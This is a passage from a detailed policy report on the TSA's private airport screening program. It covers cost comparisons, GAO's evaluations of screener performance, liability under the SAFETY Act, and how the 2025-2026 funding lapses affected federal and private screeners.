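| At award, TSA's own cost | $10.0m | $8.9m | Private 11% cheaper |
| At award, total federal cost | $11.0m | $8.9m | Private 19% cheaper |
| After the change, TSA's estimate not updated | $10.0m | $10.1m | Private 1% more expensive |
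| After the change, TSA's estimate updated | $11.2m | $10.1m | Private 10% cheaper |

The last line assumes that staffing the scanners with federal screeners would also have cost $1.2 million. If TSA could have done it for less, the saving would be smaller. An outdated estimate of federal costs can also overstate the saving. TSA once removed behavior detection officers, who watched passengers for signs of stress or deception, and cut a contract's price accordingly. A comparison with the old estimate would have counted this as a saving from private screening, even though TSA would have saved the money with its own staff too.

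TSA also spends more than the contract price at a privately screened airport, because the Federal Security Director and often other federal staff remain there. Average savings calculated when contracts are awarded leave out failed contracts, such as the one in western Montana, whose replacement cost over a third more.

### After the audit

TSA agreed with all three of the audit's recommendations, and GAO has since closed them as implemented. TSA revised its method in August 2016, and the auditors, judging from the written method, concluded that it should produce reliable estimates "if followed". TSA now updates its estimate for each airport every year. If new regular flights increase the contractor's work, the agency is supposed to add to its estimate what its own staff would have cost for the same flights. It also agreed to brief Congress on the cost comparison by the end of June each year,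 and confirmed that it had done so in 2016.

These changes should have fixed the problem in the third line of the table and added newer official comparisons to the yearly briefings. GAO assessed the method, not the estimates that TSA has made with it. Roll Call's *TSA looks to privatize amid continued funding lapse woes* reports that the Trump administration, in its budget request for fiscal year 2027, said the program already costs less than federal screening at the airports that use it. The article gives no amount for that saving.

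### Where could a saving come from?

TSA's 2008 argument is still somewhat persuasive, because contractors control so little and also need a profit. GAO thought it understandable, given these limits, that costs might not differ much. The bids suggest that companies have found some savings anyway.

Most of the saving must come from labor. In the illustration, labor would account for about $8.4 million of the $11.0 million total federal cost, using the audit's average labor share of 76 percent. If the whole $2.1 million saving came from labor, the company would have to spend a quarter less on labor than the government would. It could reduce that spending by scheduling fewer hours, losing fewer trained people, or spending less on pay and benefits. Some of the saving probably comes from overhead, and some may exist only because TSA's estimate was too high.

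In 2026 the argument was about pay. Rep. Lou Correa, a California Democrat, told a House hearing in May that the program "is built on cutting officers' pay" (Correa 2026, *Opening Statement of Rep. Lou Correa*). He reasoned that contractors must follow TSA's procedures and employ roughly as many staff, so their profit has to come from wages. He said contractors only have to match TSA's entry-level salary. A federal screener with 20 years' experience whose airport switched would have to accept entry-level pay or lose the job.

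David Cummins, the president's nominee to run TSA, gave the administration's side at his confirmation hearing. He said that Kansas City's contractor paid entry-level screeners more than the government did and that its benefits were "very comparable", according to *Airports Are Opting for Private Security Over the TSA* in the libertarian magazine Reason. The article took this to mean that federal screeners could expect higher pay.

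Cummins and Correa could both be right, because Cummins was talking about new screeners at one airport and Correa about experienced ones. A company could pay recruits more than TSA does and still pay a 20-year veteran much less than TSA would. A comparison of private and federal pay by length of service would settle the question, but neither man offered one.

Correa's argument has a weak point in its assumption that a company cannot save money by using fewer staff. FirstLine accused Akal of planning to do that at Kansas City. A contractor that can use fewer hours can make a profit without cutting wages. This may not be good for security, but it is a different problem from the one Correa described.

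The 11 percent leaves out any saving from replacing long-serving federal staff with lower-paid workers, because the ceiling assumes similar pay on both sides. If Correa is right, private screening saves the government more than the bids suggest, and part of the saving comes from screeners' lower pay. The annual internal report would have captured this saving because it uses average federal pay.

Lower pay might also cost money later if more screeners leave. Correa said that airports with private screeners have higher attrition than federal ones, but committee staff found in 2011 that attrition was lower at San Francisco than at Los Angeles. The official data were not reliable enough to settle the question in 2012. GAO reported that contractors supplied their own attrition figures, TSA did not check them, and contractors did not have to use TSA's definition of attrition.

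Both sides have also complained about borrowed screeners. Correa said TSA had at times sent its own officers to privately screened airports that could not keep enough staff. Mica made a similar complaint about federally screened airports in 2011. According to AJOT's *tsa cooking the books uncovered*, he said TSA used its mobile screening unit mostly to fill gaps at airports with high attrition. At least three of the five airports that TSA had recently refused to let into the program had relied on the unit, permanently or for months at a time. TSA pays for travel, lodging and meals on each deployment. A fair comparison would charge these costs to the airport that needed the help, whether its screeners were federal or private.

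### The $52 million in the 2027 budget

In its budget request for fiscal year 2027, the administration estimated that wider use of private screeners would save about $52 million. It planned to require smaller airports to join the program, about 250 of them by Correa's count. According to Reason, the estimate is based on the government spending $477.3 million more on the program and $529.3 million less on its own personnel.

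So the administration expected contractors to do the work for about 10 percent less than federal staff. That is close to the 11 percent average discount in the 2015 audit, and it is plausible if small airports attract similar bids. But the $52 million saving is the difference between two much larger numbers, so it would disappear if the contracts cost 11 percent more than planned.

The past discounts may also be a poor guide to costs under compulsory membership. They came from airports that chose to apply, and from tenders in which TSA could reject every bid above its ceiling and keep its own screeners. If an airport had to use a contractor, TSA would need an acceptable bid, and companies would know that. Some of the smallest airports might attract only one bidder. Roll Call reported that TSA's acting head, Ha Nguyen McNeill, told a House subcommittee that the administration was still working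 on the legislation.

Switching would also cost money. Reason reports that the budget proposed cutting 9,439 full-time TSA employees. If half of them accepted a transfer with $10,000 toward the move, as TSA offered in Montana, the payments would cost about $47 million, nearly all of the first year's saving. This would be a one-time expense, and the administration may have planned for it differently.

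But the real saving could be larger than $52 million. If the $529.3 million counts only what TSA itself spends on its staff, it leaves out part of their pensions and other costs that other parts of the government pay. At the 2015 average, those would add about $52 million a year to the cost of federal screening, which would double the saving.

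## Do private screeners find threats and move passengers as well as federal ones?

Consultants, TSA and GAO compared private and federal screeners between 2004 and 2012 and mostly found them about equal, with small differences in both directions. None of these comparisons could fully separate the effect of the screeners from the effect of the airports where they worked, and the Department of Homeland Security keeps the most important results secret.

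### What TSA can measure

TSA checks its screeners in several ways, most of which GAO described in its 2012 audit of the program.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Projected threat images | Whether a screener spots a fake weapon on the X-ray screen | Pat-downs, bag searches and false alarms |
| Recertification tests | Skill in yearly exams and role-played searches | How screeners work when nobody is grading them |
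| Covert tests | Whether screeners stop an undercover tester | Threats that the standard tests do not include |
| PACE evaluations | How an undercover visitor rates screeners' instructions and manner | Whether they find anything |
| Wait times | How long passengers queue | Whether screeners, flight schedules or the building caused the queue |
| Attrition | How many screeners leave | Differences in how TSA and contractors define it |
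| Customer contacts | Praise and complaints to TSA's contact center | Comment cards at the airport and letters to TSA's head |

The X-ray machines test screeners on the job by occasionally adding a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real carry-on bag. The screener should press a "threat" button, and the machine then displays a message that the threat was fictional. The detection rate is the share of these added images that screeners catch.

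This rate doesn't count false alarms. A screener who flags every second bag will catch many of the images, but colleagues will have to search the extra bags and the queue will grow. The type of X-ray machine also affects the rate, and TSA officials told GAO that a comparison of private and federal screeners should account for it.

Covert tests come closest to measuring whether screeners would catch a real threat. In TSA's local tests, someone the screeners do not recognize tries to get a knife, a gun or a simulated bomb through the checkpoint or into checked baggage. Until fiscal year 2011 each airport picked its own tests, so one that chose easy tests could have scored better, much as the FAA's screeners did in 1999. TSA's Office of Inspections also runs "red team" tests, which look for weaknesses in the whole system. GAO decided not to use those results to compare private and federal screeners,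 for reasons it could not publish.

### The pilot and the covert tests of 2004

TSA hired the consulting firm BearingPoint to compare the five pilot airports with federally screened ones. According to Government Executive's *Study fuels fight over use of private airport screeners* (2004), the evaluation ran from 1 December 2003 to 19 March 2004, and private screeners compared favorably with federal ones. The Washington Times (2004) reported more modest results by airport, with private screeners doing better only at Kansas City and about the same at San Francisco. It reported that BearingPoint had too little data to find a difference at the other three airports.

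The favorable verdict therefore rested largely on one airport and its contractor, FirstLine.

The pilot's design, as well as its small size, made comparison difficult. According to GAO, TSA meant the pilot to test the flexibility that contractors might bring to an airport, but then gave them little chance to do anything differently. Officials said they wanted consistent procedures at every airport. GAO told Congress in April 2004 that the pilot's design did not allow an effective evaluation of differences in performance or the reasons for them. BearingPoint's evaluation director, Patrick Pacious, told a House subcommittee that the design "severely limits the opportunity for difference in the two models", the aviation news site FlightGlobal reported.

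Clark Kent Ervin, then inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, reviewed the pilot separately and presented his findings at the same hearing, on 22 April 2004 (*Statement of Clark Kent Ervin*, 2004). Undercover testers had got many mock bombs and weapons past screeners, and Ervin said private and federal screeners "performed about the same ... equally poorly" (Los Angeles Times, *Airport Screening Still Found Leaky*). GAO supported his conclusion. Lawmakers who had seen the classified results said almost as many dangerous items got past screeners as before September 2001 (The Christian Science Monitor, *US looks to improve air-travel screening*).

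Rep. Peter DeFazio of Oregon, the committee's senior Democrat, said that screening was no better than it had been 17 years earlier, when the airlines were responsible for it. The Washington Times reported that he blamed the equipment and said better technology could reduce the lapses. Private and federal screeners used the same machines, so if he was right, it is not surprising that they did equally badly.

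San Francisco's airport director, John Martin, was happier with the pilot. He told the subcommittee that it had brought "state-of-the-art security" and excellent customer service, according to the San Francisco Chronicle.

A year later, the Associated Press reported a different result. According to *Private Screeners Outperform Gov't Workers* (Miller, 2005), a congressional investigation had found private screeners better than federal ones at detecting dangerous objects. Miller's source was a House member who had seen the classified report, so the public had to rely on that member's summary.

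Screeners also do better when they know a test is coming. After leaving the department, Ervin wrote another *Statement of Clark Kent Ervin* (2007) for a House hearing on whether TSA had tipped off screeners about covert tests. Any tip-offs would probably make federal screeners look better in a comparison, because TSA tests its own employees at most airports and a contractor's employees at the rest.

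### Two studies without covert tests

Catapult Consultants, which TSA hired in 2007 to study costs, also compared performance over fiscal years 2004 to 2007 on four measures: projected threat images, recertification, wait times and customer satisfaction. It compared six private airports with six federal ones it considered similar, and with the average for each airport's risk category. In its cost analysis, for example, it had matched San Francisco with Boston Logan and Tupelo with Paducah, Kentucky. GAO reported in 2009 that, overall, the private airports did as well as the federal ones or better.

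Catapult said it had chosen measures that were nationally standardized and had large enough samples, but it seems doubtful that two of them, customer service and wait times, were standardized. TSA left customer service out of its own study because it could not be sure that airports had collected the data in the same way. GAO later rejected wait times for the same reason, although it was looking at data from 2009 to 2011.

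TSA published its own study in February 2008, using 2007 data. It kept the threat images and recertification tests and added the share of passengers who waited less than ten minutes, the longest waits, and how much of the checkpoint's capacity was in use. TSA called an airport "average" if its score fell within one standard deviation of the mean for its risk category. Most of the six privately screened airports were average.

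That test was easy to pass. If scores follow a bell curve, about 68 percent of airports count as average, or roughly four in six. If private screening lowered an airport's score by half a standard deviation, about 62 percent of private airports would still count as average, which is also roughly four in six. TSA's method could hardly have detected a difference of that size.

GAO criticized the study for not explaining its choice of measures and for not accounting for differences in airports' size or layout. It also wanted statistical tests to indicate whether the differences in results could be due to chance. TSA officials said the tests were unnecessary because the study covered only five measures, but the number of measures doesn't affect whether a gap between six airports and the rest is real.

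### What GAO found in 2012

GAO then did its own analysis, comparing each of the 16 private airports with the average for its risk category and with the national average, using data from fiscal years 2009 to 2011. It also matched five private airports with five federal ones of similar size, but it used those pairs for interviews, not for the performance results.

| Measure | Private airports compared with their category average |
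|---|---|
| Recertification pass rate | Above average in most instances |
| Projected threat images | Above average in about half of instances |
| PACE evaluations | Most airports below average |
| Local covert tests | Not published |

An "instance" was usually one airport's result for one year. GAO called the differences slight and said they could not be attributed entirely to who employed the screeners, because other factors affect the scores. For example, airports near tourist destinations have more infrequent flyers who do not know the rules, so screeners have to search more bags.

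The result for threat images is about what you would expect if private and federal screeners were equally good, because an ordinary airport should be above average about half the time. The PACE result is weaker evidence than it sounds. TSA had only just begun these evaluations, and only six private airports were large enough for them, so "most" could mean four. Six coin tosses will give at least four tails by chance about a third of the time.

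The better recertification results may be real, but contractors also had a strong reason to prepare their staff for those exams. TSA reviewed each contractor every month on up to ten measures, including recertification and threat images, and could end the contract of a company that fell short. At San Francisco and Kansas City, some of these measures also affected the contractor's award fee.

### Why the public cannot check the results

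GAO gave Congress the full report in November 2012 and published a shorter version in December. The Department of Homeland Security had ruled that the detailed results were sensitive security information, which the law protects from disclosure. GAO left the local covert test results out of both versions because they were classified.

Some secrecy is justified because publishing each airport's detection rate would help an attacker choose a target. The program is so small that even an average can reveal a single airport's rate. In 2012, San Francisco was the only category X airport with private screeners, so an average for privately screened airports in that category would have been San Francisco's own rate.

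A single figure for all 16 airports would have revealed much less, while still letting the public learn whether the gap was closer to one percentage point or ten. Without it, people who have seen the secret results can describe them however they like. The department that decides what to withhold also runs the program. GAO's word "slightly" is more reliable than a politician's account because GAO's auditors are independent and worked with the data themselves, but it doesn't give the size of the gap.

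### TSA's duty to check

Before TSA hires a company, section 44920 requires the head of TSA to determine, and certify to Congress, that the company's screening services and protection will be at least equal to what federal staff would provide at that airport.

TSA took years to set up a regular way of checking that this was still true after it signed a contract. In November 2004 it told GAO that it would build on BearingPoint's measures, which included how well screeners detected test objects such as guns and knives. By early 2006 it had drafted 14 measures for contractors and set targets for ten of them. One target was that every new screener should complete the required training before starting work. The Department of Homeland Security had not approved the measures, and officials could not tell GAO which DHS office was supposed to.

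In 2012 TSA still did not track private screeners as a group. It kept its monthly reviews on paper, which made it hard to follow a contractor's performance over time. Seven small airports in Montana shared one contract, so TSA reviewed them together. Officials told GAO that they wanted every airport to operate at its best, not for privately screened airports to match federally screened ones. Congress had set a more specific standard, though the officials' goal may be a sensible way to run an agency.

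GAO recommended that TSA regularly compare private and federal screening, and TSA agreed. In January 2013, TSA issued the first of its annual reports on the program, a series that also includes its cost comparison. According to GAO, TSA compared private airports with the averages for their category and for all airports on threat images, recertification and PACE evaluations. In September 2013, TSA ordered its program office to verify every year that private screening was at least as good as federal screening. GAO accepted that this met its recommendation.

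This check is weaker than the legal standard in two ways. First, the three measures leave out covert tests, TSA's most realistic evidence of protection. Second, the legal standard is what federal staff would achieve at the same airport, but TSA used averages from other airports. A private airport with an awkward checkpoint could therefore fall below average even if its screeners were better than federal staff would be there.

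The independent study that Congress ordered in 2014 was supposed to cover cost, security effectiveness, the number of passengers screened, wait times and customer satisfaction. GAO credited the study's contractor with recognizing how hard it is to compare airports that differ so much, but criticized it for drawing conclusions about all the airports in the study when data were missing for many of them.

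### Why a fair comparison is hard

One problem with the comparison is that few airports use private screeners, and most of those are small. In 2012, ten of the 16 were in categories III and IV. Small airports produce few test results, so a difference that matters for security can fail to show up in them.

The real detection rates are secret, but suppose that federal screeners catch 80 percent of test objects and private screeners catch 75 percent. An analyst would need about 1,100 tests of each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that gap at the usual standard of statistical significance. Running that many at one airport during BearingPoint's 110-day evaluation would have required ten covert tests a day.

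Airports also choose whether to join, and the ones that do may be unusual. Officials at three of the six airports with private screeners that GAO visited for its 2009 review said that TSA had suggested they apply because it was short of staff. If those airports were hard to staff, a contractor there would have had a harder job than TSA did elsewhere, and the comparison would understate how well private screeners perform. But an airport whose managers care enough about screening to apply may run its checkpoints better anyway, which would make private screeners look better than they are.

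Even a perfect study might find little difference, because contractors must follow TSA's procedures and often hire its former screeners. By 2012, contractors had sent TSA more than 200 ideas for improving recruiting, training and security procedures. GAO gave one example, holding orientations for applicants before hiring them, which may reduce turnover but has little to do with detecting threats.

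Airports that switch between private and federal screeners could provide better evidence. An analyst could measure how an airport's scores changed after the switch, then subtract the change over the same period at similar airports that did not switch. This would remove the effect of anything that stayed the same, such as the building. Bozeman, which has switched in both directions, would be a good place to try this, though the analyst would have to leave out the months around each handover.

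### Queues and customer service

GAO did not compare private and federal wait times, though they should be easier to compare than detection and TSA does not have to keep them secret from attackers. One reason was that airports measured waits differently. Staff at some airports handed a card to the last person in line and timed how long it took to come back. Some airports stopped the clock when the passenger reached the officer who checks documents, and others stopped it after the metal detector or body scanner. The other reason was that in March 2010 TSA stopped collecting precise times every hour and began recording only waits of more than 20 or 30 minutes.

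The machines automatically count how many passengers each lane screens per hour, but this count can mislead too. It may be low because the screeners are slow or because few passengers are flying. At one airport GAO visited, most passengers came through around lunchtime, and the lanes were nearly idle in the morning and evening.

GAO surveyed all 28 airport operators that had applied to the program by April 2012, and 26 replied. Fourteen said that better customer service was or could be an advantage of private screening to a "great" or "very great" extent. Thirteen said the same about flexibility in assigning staff. Few saw disadvantages, although four were concerned about losing federal screening services.

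Airport operators have a commercial reason to care about service. Some told GAO that passengers who have a bad experience with a screener blame the airport. Those passengers may then choose another airport or another way to travel, which matters most to small airports.

The survey is fairly good evidence of why airports apply, but not of whether private screeners treat passengers better. All 26 operators who replied had applied to the program, and GAO warned that such operators might view it more favorably. Ten of them did not have private screeners at the time, so they were describing what they hoped for or remembered. TSA officials said that federal screeners can provide similar service.

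One operator in the program said that contractors were more flexible because they could split a screener's day into two shifts to cover the morning and evening flights, and TSA could not. TSA officials replied that TSA managers may do the same when operations require it, and that all category IV airports and many in category III already used split shifts. If TSA is right, the contractors' only advantage here may be that they are quicker to use split shifts.

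## Who is liable if a private screener misses an attack?

Any checkpoint will sometimes miss a weapon, whoever staffs it. When the SPP opened to all commercial airports in November 2004, it was uncertain who would have to compensate the victims if a private screener missed a weapon used in an attack. If a federal screener makes the mistake, the victims have a claim against the United States. A contractor's mistake could make the company liable, and perhaps also the airport, because it had chosen private screeners over federal ones.

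In 2004, GAO interviewed 26 airport operators that had not applied to the program. Twenty said they would not apply in the first year. GAO recorded 13 of those 20 as worried about the airport's liability after a terrorist attack, and 16 as satisfied with federal screeners or seeing no benefit in switching. In 2005, AviationPros' *Regional Airports Seek To Opt Out Of Federal Screening Program* gave liability more weight, attributing most airports' reluctance to fear of lawsuits and the belief that they would have little say over which company they got.

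TSA told airports that they should not be liable if they did no screening themselves, because they controlled neither the standards nor the screeners. But this was only an opinion, and TSA conceded that a court would most likely decide liability on the facts of each case.

The companies were worried about liability too. Another attack "could wipe out everybody, not just us", a spokesman for Covenant, San Francisco's contractor, said in Government Executive's *Airport security contractors want government protection against lawsuits* (2004). He thought perhaps only the largest companies could afford the insurance. Of six companies considering joining the program, five told GAO that liability protection would greatly affect their decision.

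### What the SAFETY Act does for a screening company

Congress passed the Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002, or SAFETY Act, so that fear of lawsuits would not keep anti-terrorism products off the market. The act's definition of "technology" includes services, so a company that supplies screeners can apply for protection. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) decides whether to grant it and offers two levels of protection.

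The lower level is called designation. DHS weighs seven criteria, including whether the service has proved useful, how much liability the seller faces, and whether the seller would probably withhold the service without protection. A designated company must carry the amount of liability insurance DHS requires, and the Act caps its total liability for one attack at that amount. DHS cannot require more insurance than the company can reasonably buy on the world market without badly distorting the price of its service.

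Designation also changes the lawsuit itself. Under the U.S. Code's *Litigation management* section:

- Only a federal court can hear the case, although it mostly applies the law of the state where the attack happened.
- Victims cannot collect punitive damages, or interest for the time before the judgment.
- Only people who were physically harmed can collect for pain, grief and similar losses, and the company pays only in proportion to its share of the responsibility.
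- The court subtracts whatever the victims receive from other sources because of the attack.

According to the DHS regulation in FindLaw's *Litigation management*, victims can sue only the seller, not the buyer or the seller's suppliers, over how the service performed.

The higher level, certification, requires DHS to find that the service will perform as intended, meets the seller's own specifications and is safe to use. Courts must then presume that the company has the "government contractor defense", which the Supreme Court set out for equipment makers in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corporation* (1988). Under *Boyle*, a manufacturer is not liable for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the manufacturer warned the government of any dangers it alone knew about. Later court rulings on the ordinary defense should not weaken the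 SAFETY Act version, because DHS's guidance treats that version as fixed by statute, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OSAI Issues Guidance on the Government Contractor Defense for Certified Anti-Terror Technologies* (2015).

Victims can defeat the presumption only by showing that the company committed fraud or willful misconduct when it submitted information to DHS. Showing that screeners were careless at the checkpoint is not enough. This extends the original idea well beyond designs the government approved, to cover a screener's lapse of attention.

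Neither level applies unless the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that the attack was an act of terrorism. The attack must be unlawful, cause harm in the United States or to a US airline, and involve a weapon or method intended to cause mass destruction, injury or other loss. The Secretary also heads the department that hired the screening company, so has an interest in the outcome.

### What GAO found missing in 2006

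In March 2005 TSA's head, David Stone, told Congress that within 30 days the agency would send DHS a recommendation on liability protection for screening companies, according to Government Executive's *Aviation-screening firms may get some liability protection* (2005). By the time of a GAO report a year later, three of the four pilot contractors (Covenant, FirstLine and McNeil) had designation. The fourth, the Jackson Hole Airport Board, had not applied.

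None of the companies had certification. DHS said it could not tell whether they were performing as intended until TSA finished its performance standards. DHS was partly responsible for that delay because it had not yet approved the draft measures.

The companies also had limited insurance against terrorism. Two of the four had policies that covered it, but both thought the coverage was too small for a major attack. Another had $50 million of general liability coverage that excluded terrorism. Still, none said it would leave the program if it was not certified, and one said it had already invested too much time and money to leave.

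The SAFETY Act limits or blocks claims against the companies, so victims bear any loss above the cap. The government did not offer to indemnify the companies (pay their losses for them), though Congress has authorized indemnification for other contractors. Briefing Papers (2007), a series for government contract lawyers, lists Public Law 85-804 for national defense contracts and the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear work.

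Airport screening companies still have no such guarantee under section 44920, but SAFETY Act protection has become easier to get. DHS's *Block Designation Notice* (July 2020) declared that companies in the SPP, as a group, met the criteria for designation. A company then only had to apply, show its insurance and finances, and have TSA's program office confirm its name. DHS expected to answer within 90 days. The notice was to run until 31 July 2025, without affecting designations companies already held. Certification still required a separate application.

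Covenant Aviation Security says on its website that it has both designation and certification for its work in the program. DHS approved Covenant's screening services in September 2022 and lists the term as lasting until March 2029. Punta Gorda's contractor, Aviation Security Management, won approval that October for a term ending in November 2025, according to DHS's *Approved Technologies* list.

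Covenant Aviation Security's marketing document *A Proven Record of Success* overstates the law's protection when it describes clients as "indemnified from any liability" for a qualifying act of terrorism. The Act protects a seller's customers from lawsuits over the service, but it does not create a fund to pay anyone's losses.

### The airport's own protection

Congress dealt with the airports separately, in October 2005, through section 547 of DHS's annual funding law. The provision is now subsection (g) of section 44920 of the U.S. Code. It protects an airport operator from damages claims, in state or federal court, over two things:

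- its decision to apply for private screeners, or not to apply;
- negligence, gross negligence or intentional wrongdoing by a private screening company working under a federal contract, by that company's employees, or by federal screeners.

The airport operator remains liable for "its own acts or omissions related to its security responsibilities". If an attacker came in through a gate that the airport was supposed to guard, the victims could still sue the airport.

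This immunity is broader than the SAFETY Act's protection because it does not depend on an act of terrorism or an application to DHS. It also covers claims for contribution or indemnity, so a company that has paid the victims cannot recover a share from the airport. It applies equally under federal and private screening, so switching does not increase an airport's liability for screeners' mistakes.

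An airport that acts as its own screening company probably gains much less. Its screeners' mistakes would arguably be its own acts, and it would need SAFETY Act protection like any other contractor.

The provision seems to have resolved the airports' main worry. GAO followed up with two of the three operators that had raised liability with it. One said its concern was resolved, and the other had not yet read the provision. The drawbacks GAO summarized from its 2012 survey of airports that had applied to the program were satisfaction with federal screeners and the disruption of switching, not liability. However, airports that feared lawsuits may not have applied.

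### One missed weapon at two checkpoints

Suppose an attacker carries a bomb through a checkpoint and kills passengers on a plane. The families' provable losses come to $400 million after subtracting other compensation, and DHS had required the screening company to carry $100 million of insurance. Both figures are invented.

At a private checkpoint, the families cannot sue the airport over the screening. They can sue the screening company, but their case depends on the company's SAFETY Act status. If the company has neither designation nor certification, or if the Secretary does not call the attack terrorism, ordinary state negligence law applies. The company could then owe the full $400 million, though it would probably go bankrupt before paying it all. If the company has designation, its liability is capped at $100 million for all the families together, or 25 cents for each dollar they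 lost. If it also has certification, they will probably get nothing from it.

The families would have one good argument against the cap. DHS's sample wording for designations covers a company's screening services "if they are in compliance with" TSA's procedures and contract. A screener who missed the bomb by skipping a required step was not complying, so a court might find that the designation did not cover that screening. The same breach could then help prove negligence and remove the cap. The company would reply that protection against lawsuits is worth little if it disappears whenever someone makes a mistake.

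The families might also try to sue the government, but the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which allows negligence claims against the United States, does not cover the mistakes of contractors' employees. A claim that TSA's own supervisors were negligent might have a better chance. The government would probably answer that it bought the service, and that the DHS regulation bars lawsuits against buyers.

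If federal employees had staffed the checkpoint, the families would sue the United States under the same 1946 Act, which makes it liable for its employees' negligence roughly as a private employer would be under state law. They could not sue the screener personally. They would first have to file a claim with TSA, and if the case went to court, a judge would decide it without a jury and could not award punitive damages. The Act does not cap total damages. Its exception for policy judgments would probably block a claim that TSA should have bought better machines, but not a claim that a screener ignored a mandatory procedure.

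| Who staffs the checkpoint | Whom the families sue over the screening | Most they could collect of $400 million |
|---|---|---|
| Company without SAFETY Act protection | The company | $400 million in law, but in practice its insurance and assets |
| Company with designation | The company, in federal court | $100 million |
| Company with certification | The company, which will probably win | Nothing, unless it misled DHS |
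| TSA | The United States | $400 million |

So the families could be much worse off if the attack got through a private checkpoint, even though private and federal checkpoints follow the same federal procedures. Moving to private screeners shifts part of the risk from the Treasury to the victims, and none of the cost comparisons between private and federal screening included this. Congress could still compensate the victims itself, as it did after September 2001.

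### Does a cap make companies careless?

DeFazio, the House Democrat who had blamed the equipment for failed covert tests, opposed protecting the companies and airports from liability. He asked in Fox News' *Congress Expected to Clear Private Screener Hurdle* why companies needed the government to cap their liability if private screening was so good. The economic version of his objection is that a company will spend less on preventing a disaster if it will not have to pay for all the damage.

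In the example, suppose better training would cut the yearly chance of the attack by one in a thousand. The training would then be worth $400,000 a year to society, and a company liable for the whole loss would spend up to that much on it. With a $100 million cap, the company would spend at most $100,000, and only if its insurer charged careful companies less. With certification, it would spend almost nothing.

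But unlimited liability would not give a small company the full incentive either, because it cannot lose more than it owns. A company with $50 million in assets and no terrorism insurance has less at stake than one with a $100 million cap, and its victims would collect less. The SAFETY Act's insurance requirement may therefore leave some victims better off. Liability alone also seems to have been a weak incentive in the 1990s, before the Act existed, when airlines still hired companies that paid screeners about $6 an hour.

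Supporters of the program can reply that TSA's supervision holds contractors accountable in place of lawsuits. Federal supervisors watch the checkpoint, undercover testers probe it, and the company can lose its contract. *A promised answer!* (HSVTSO Dean, 2008), a post on a travelers' forum, reproduces an old TSA answer warning that security breaches could affect whether a contractor kept its work.

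Akal's contract at Kansas City was worth about $109 million over five years. If 5 percent of that was profit, losing the contract at the start would cost the company about $5.4 million. To replace the $300,000 of incentive that the cap removes, the training would have to cut the chance of losing the contract by about 5.5 percentage points. That seems achievable if TSA tests often and acts on the results, because failed tests are far more common than attacks.

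TSA may not always act on a contractor's failures. Its power to end a contract under section 44920 depends on repeated failures, so one missed weapon might not be enough. Replacing a contractor is also expensive, as TSA found in western Montana.

Federal screening depends on supervision at least as much as private screening does. The government usually pays large negligence judgments from a general Treasury fund, so TSA would pay little or nothing in damages from its own budget for a missed bomb, and the screener would owe nothing.

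## What happens to private screening when federal funding lapses?

When Congress fails to fund DHS, TSA cannot pay its staff but can make most of them work. The Antideficiency Act stops agencies from spending money that Congress has not provided, except on work that protects life and property. About 95 percent of TSA's employees, more than 61,000 people, fall under that exception and are paid after the lapse ends.

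TSA has usually set aside, or "obligated", money for a private screening company's contract before a lapse begins. During a lapse, the company can draw on that money or pay its staff from its own funds and wait for TSA to settle the bill. Companies seem to have done both in the two long lapses of fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025.

### Two long lapses in seven months

The first lapse shut down much of the government for 43 days from 1 October 2025. About 1,110 federal screeners left in October and November, over 25 percent more than in the same months of 2024, and many blamed the missed pay, according to February written testimony by TSA's acting head (McNeill, 2026, *Oversight Hearing*). Houston's George Bush Intercontinental closed half its checkpoints and had lines of over two hours, according to AeroXplorer's *SFO TSA Officers Still Getting Paid Despite Government Shutdown*,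 while San Francisco ran normally.

The second lapse affected only DHS and lasted 76 days, from 14 February to 30 April 2026. It began after Democrats in Congress refused to fund the department because of its immigration enforcement. On 25 March McNeill (2026), in *Funding Lapse and Security Gaps*, told a House committee that TSA employees had worked 87 days of the fiscal year without pay. Absences at checkpoints had risen from 4 percent of scheduled staff to 11 percent, and to over 40 percent at several airports. Some passengers had waited more than four and a half hours. The next day, 11.8 percent of scheduled staff, over 3,450 people, were absent, according to DHS figures in an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2026).

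The queues came mainly from absences, not resignations. McNeill said TSA had lost around 460 screeners by 24 March, or about 12 a day. Her figures for October and November 2024, when there was no lapse, work out to between 14 and 15 a day. The seasons differ and TSA may not have counted departures in the same way, but the spring figure does not look unusual. Each departure was still hard to cover, because TSA needs four to six months to hire and train a replacement.

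Absences can cause very long lines at one airport and hardly any at another. Suppose a checkpoint can screen 2,000 people an hour, and 1,800 arrive every hour for three hours. If capacity falls in proportion to staff, then with 10 percent of its screeners absent, the checkpoint can just keep up. With 35 percent absent, it screens 1,300 an hour, the line grows by 500 an hour, and the last person to arrive waits about 70 minutes. With half absent, the wait is nearly two and a half hours.

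On 27 March President Trump signed a memorandum telling DHS to pay TSA's staff from any funds with "a reasonable and logical nexus to TSA operations" (White House, *Paying Our Great Transportation Security Administration Officers and Employees*). Most received back pay on 30 March, according to *Efficiency versus security in the transportation security agency (TSA's) public-private partnership program* (2026). On the day of the memorandum, Michigan Public (2026) reported that it was unclear where the money would come from or whether using it was legal. Rosa DeLauro of Connecticut argued that if the White House had this power, it had chosen not to use it for 41 days (House Appropriations Committee Democrats, *DeLauro Statement on Trump Administration Deciding to Stop Withholding TSA Paychecks*, 2026).

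Lines persisted at first. PBS News reported that on the day after the order, Baltimore's airport told passengers to arrive four hours early. *More airport disruptions may be coming* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that the White House warned on 29 April that the money would "soon run out". The lapse ended on 30 April.

McNeill testified again on 16 April. Roll Call reported that she said TSA had been shut down for 109 days of the fiscal year and its employees had missed nearly $1 billion in paychecks, while private screeners "have not yet missed a paycheck". The 109 days are all the days without funding, including a brief lapse between the two long ones, but TSA was paying its staff under the president's order for the last two and a half weeks of them. McNeill was also defending a plan to expand private screening, but the companies and airports agreed with her about the paychecks.

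### Where the contractors' money came from

San Francisco airport gave the simplest explanation. Its spokesman, Doug Yakel, told the Associated Press that "the money's already been allocated, the payments have already been made" (Yamat, 2026, *As another shutdown affects travelers, is privatizing TSA screenings a solution*). On its website, SFO told passengers that the screeners' pay came from "a different funding source".

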